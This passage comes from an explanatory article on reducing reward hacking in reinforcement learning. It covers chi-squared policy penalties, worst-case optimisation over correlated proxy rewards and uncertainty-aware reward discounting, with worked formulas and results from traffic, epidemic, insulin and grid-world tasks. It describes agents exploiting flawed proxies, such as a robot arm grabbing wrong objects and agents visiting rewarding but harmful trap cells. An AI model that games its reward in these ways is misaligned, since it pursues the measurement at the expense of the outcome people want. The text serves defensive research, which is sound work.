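The size of the penalty follows from a short argument. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that has variance 1 − r² and no correlation with the true reward. When training changes the policy, part of the gain in the proxy may come from this worthless remainder. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that part to √((1 − r²)χ²), so

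gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

The χ² measure penalises unusual behaviour much more heavily than the Kullback–Leibler divergence does. Suppose cars are stopped on the slip road 0.1% of the time under the base policy and 10% of the time after training. The increase adds about 10 to χ² but only about 0.46 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

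Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations each policy reaches, not only the actions it chooses. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked much like the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Nobody can calculate this kind of χ² exactly for a large task, so they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated χ² from its output.

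The table gives the true reward in three tasks, where higher is better. The last column is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks. It captured about 85% of the available improvement over the base policy for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for the epidemic. A good policy for the epidemic may be very different from the base policy, and the penalty discourages good departures as well as bad ones. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit a designer could expect, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not measure in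 practice.

The method offers little protection when the base policy already makes the mistake. In the drawer task, for example, staying closer to the base policy only delayed the rise in wrong-object failures. If the true reward counts only successes, this is not reward hacking under the definition, because the arm also opened the correct drawer more often.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

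The χ² penalty still relies on one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. They look for the policy whose worst result across all these rewards is as good as possible. If g is the gain in the rescaled proxy, the worst possible gain in the true reward is

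rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The term g² is subtracted because some of the change in behaviour produced the gain in the proxy, and an adversary cannot use that part against the policy. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8, g = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.375.

In the traffic task, the robust policy's worst-case score was −268, compared with −19,600 for the policy from the original method. But its true reward was lower, at −750 compared with −666. The base policy's true reward was −1,004, so the robust policy gave up about a quarter of the original method's improvement in exchange for protection against the worst case. It also had a lower true reward than the original method's policy in a tomato-watering grid world and a language-model task, but a higher one in the epidemic and insulin tasks.

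The designer has to choose r without knowing the true reward, and the useful range can be narrow. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues report results for settings of r from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. Only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the base policy on the true reward, and the other six did worse than it. The researchers chose 0.3 because it had the best worst-case score, which can be calculated without the true reward.

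A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out far-fetched rewards. It also shows which features leave the policy most exposed. In the traffic task, its worst-case score was 0.20 when the test used the same features as training, but fell to −0.12 when the true reward included journey time, which was not one of those features.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

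A robot can also trust a high score less when the evidence for it is inconsistent. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)].

Here μ is the average value that several learned estimates give the action, σₘ is how much those estimates disagree, and σₕ is how much human ratings of the reward disagree. The parameters λ, α and β set how strongly disagreement lowers the score. With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, an action with μ = 8, σₘ = 1 and σₕ = 3 scores 8/11 ≈ 0.73. The robot would instead choose an action with μ = 2 and no disagreement, which scores 2.

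In one grid world with rewarding but harmful trap cells, the method cut visits to the traps by 93.6%. In a smaller grid world, the agent's apparent return fell from 57.8 to 9.1 while its true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. The agent had mostly learned what to avoid, since it had stopped collecting false rewards but its true return was still negative.

The test made the traps easy to recognise, because Singha used three simulated human raters and programmed them to disagree about the traps. When the agent used only the disagreement between its own estimates, trap visits in the smaller grid still fell from 16.2 to 4, so the method does not depend entirely on the raters. But it cannot help when everyone makes the same mistake, as with the hovering gripper, because the reward is not reduced when they agree.

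The formula also raises the scores of uncertain actions when μ is negative. An action with μ = −8 and the same disagreement scores −0.73, so it ranks above an action with a certain value of −2. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score applies only when μ is positive.

### Which step each method addresses

These methods act at different points between the instruction and the robot's behaviour, so a designer can combine several of them.

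| Method | Step it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Formula, once the robot leaves its training environment | Faults that already appear in training |
| Clarifying questions | Instruction | Readings the robot never considers |
| Preference queries | Variables and formula | Anything the person cannot see in the video |
| Constraints | Formula | Harms nobody named |
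| Staying close to a base policy, or planning for the worst reward | Optimised behaviour | Mistakes the base policy already makes |
| Discounting uncertain rewards | Measurement and optimised behaviour | Errors that all the estimates and raters share |

None of these methods corrects a simulator's physics, which requires measurement or domain randomisation. A reward model that can't distinguish between two drawers also needs a separate fix, such as re-rendering the video with the unnamed objects put back.

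The methods also differ in whether they add information about the goal. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner minds it carrying coffee over a laptop. The robot can find out by asking, or the owner can state a constraint if they think of it. A base policy that copies the owner's movements may reflect the owner's preference even if nobody has stated it. Inverse reward design and worst-case planning add no such information, so they can only make the robot avoid the laptop in case the owner minds. If the owner doesn't mind, this delays the coffee unnecessarily.
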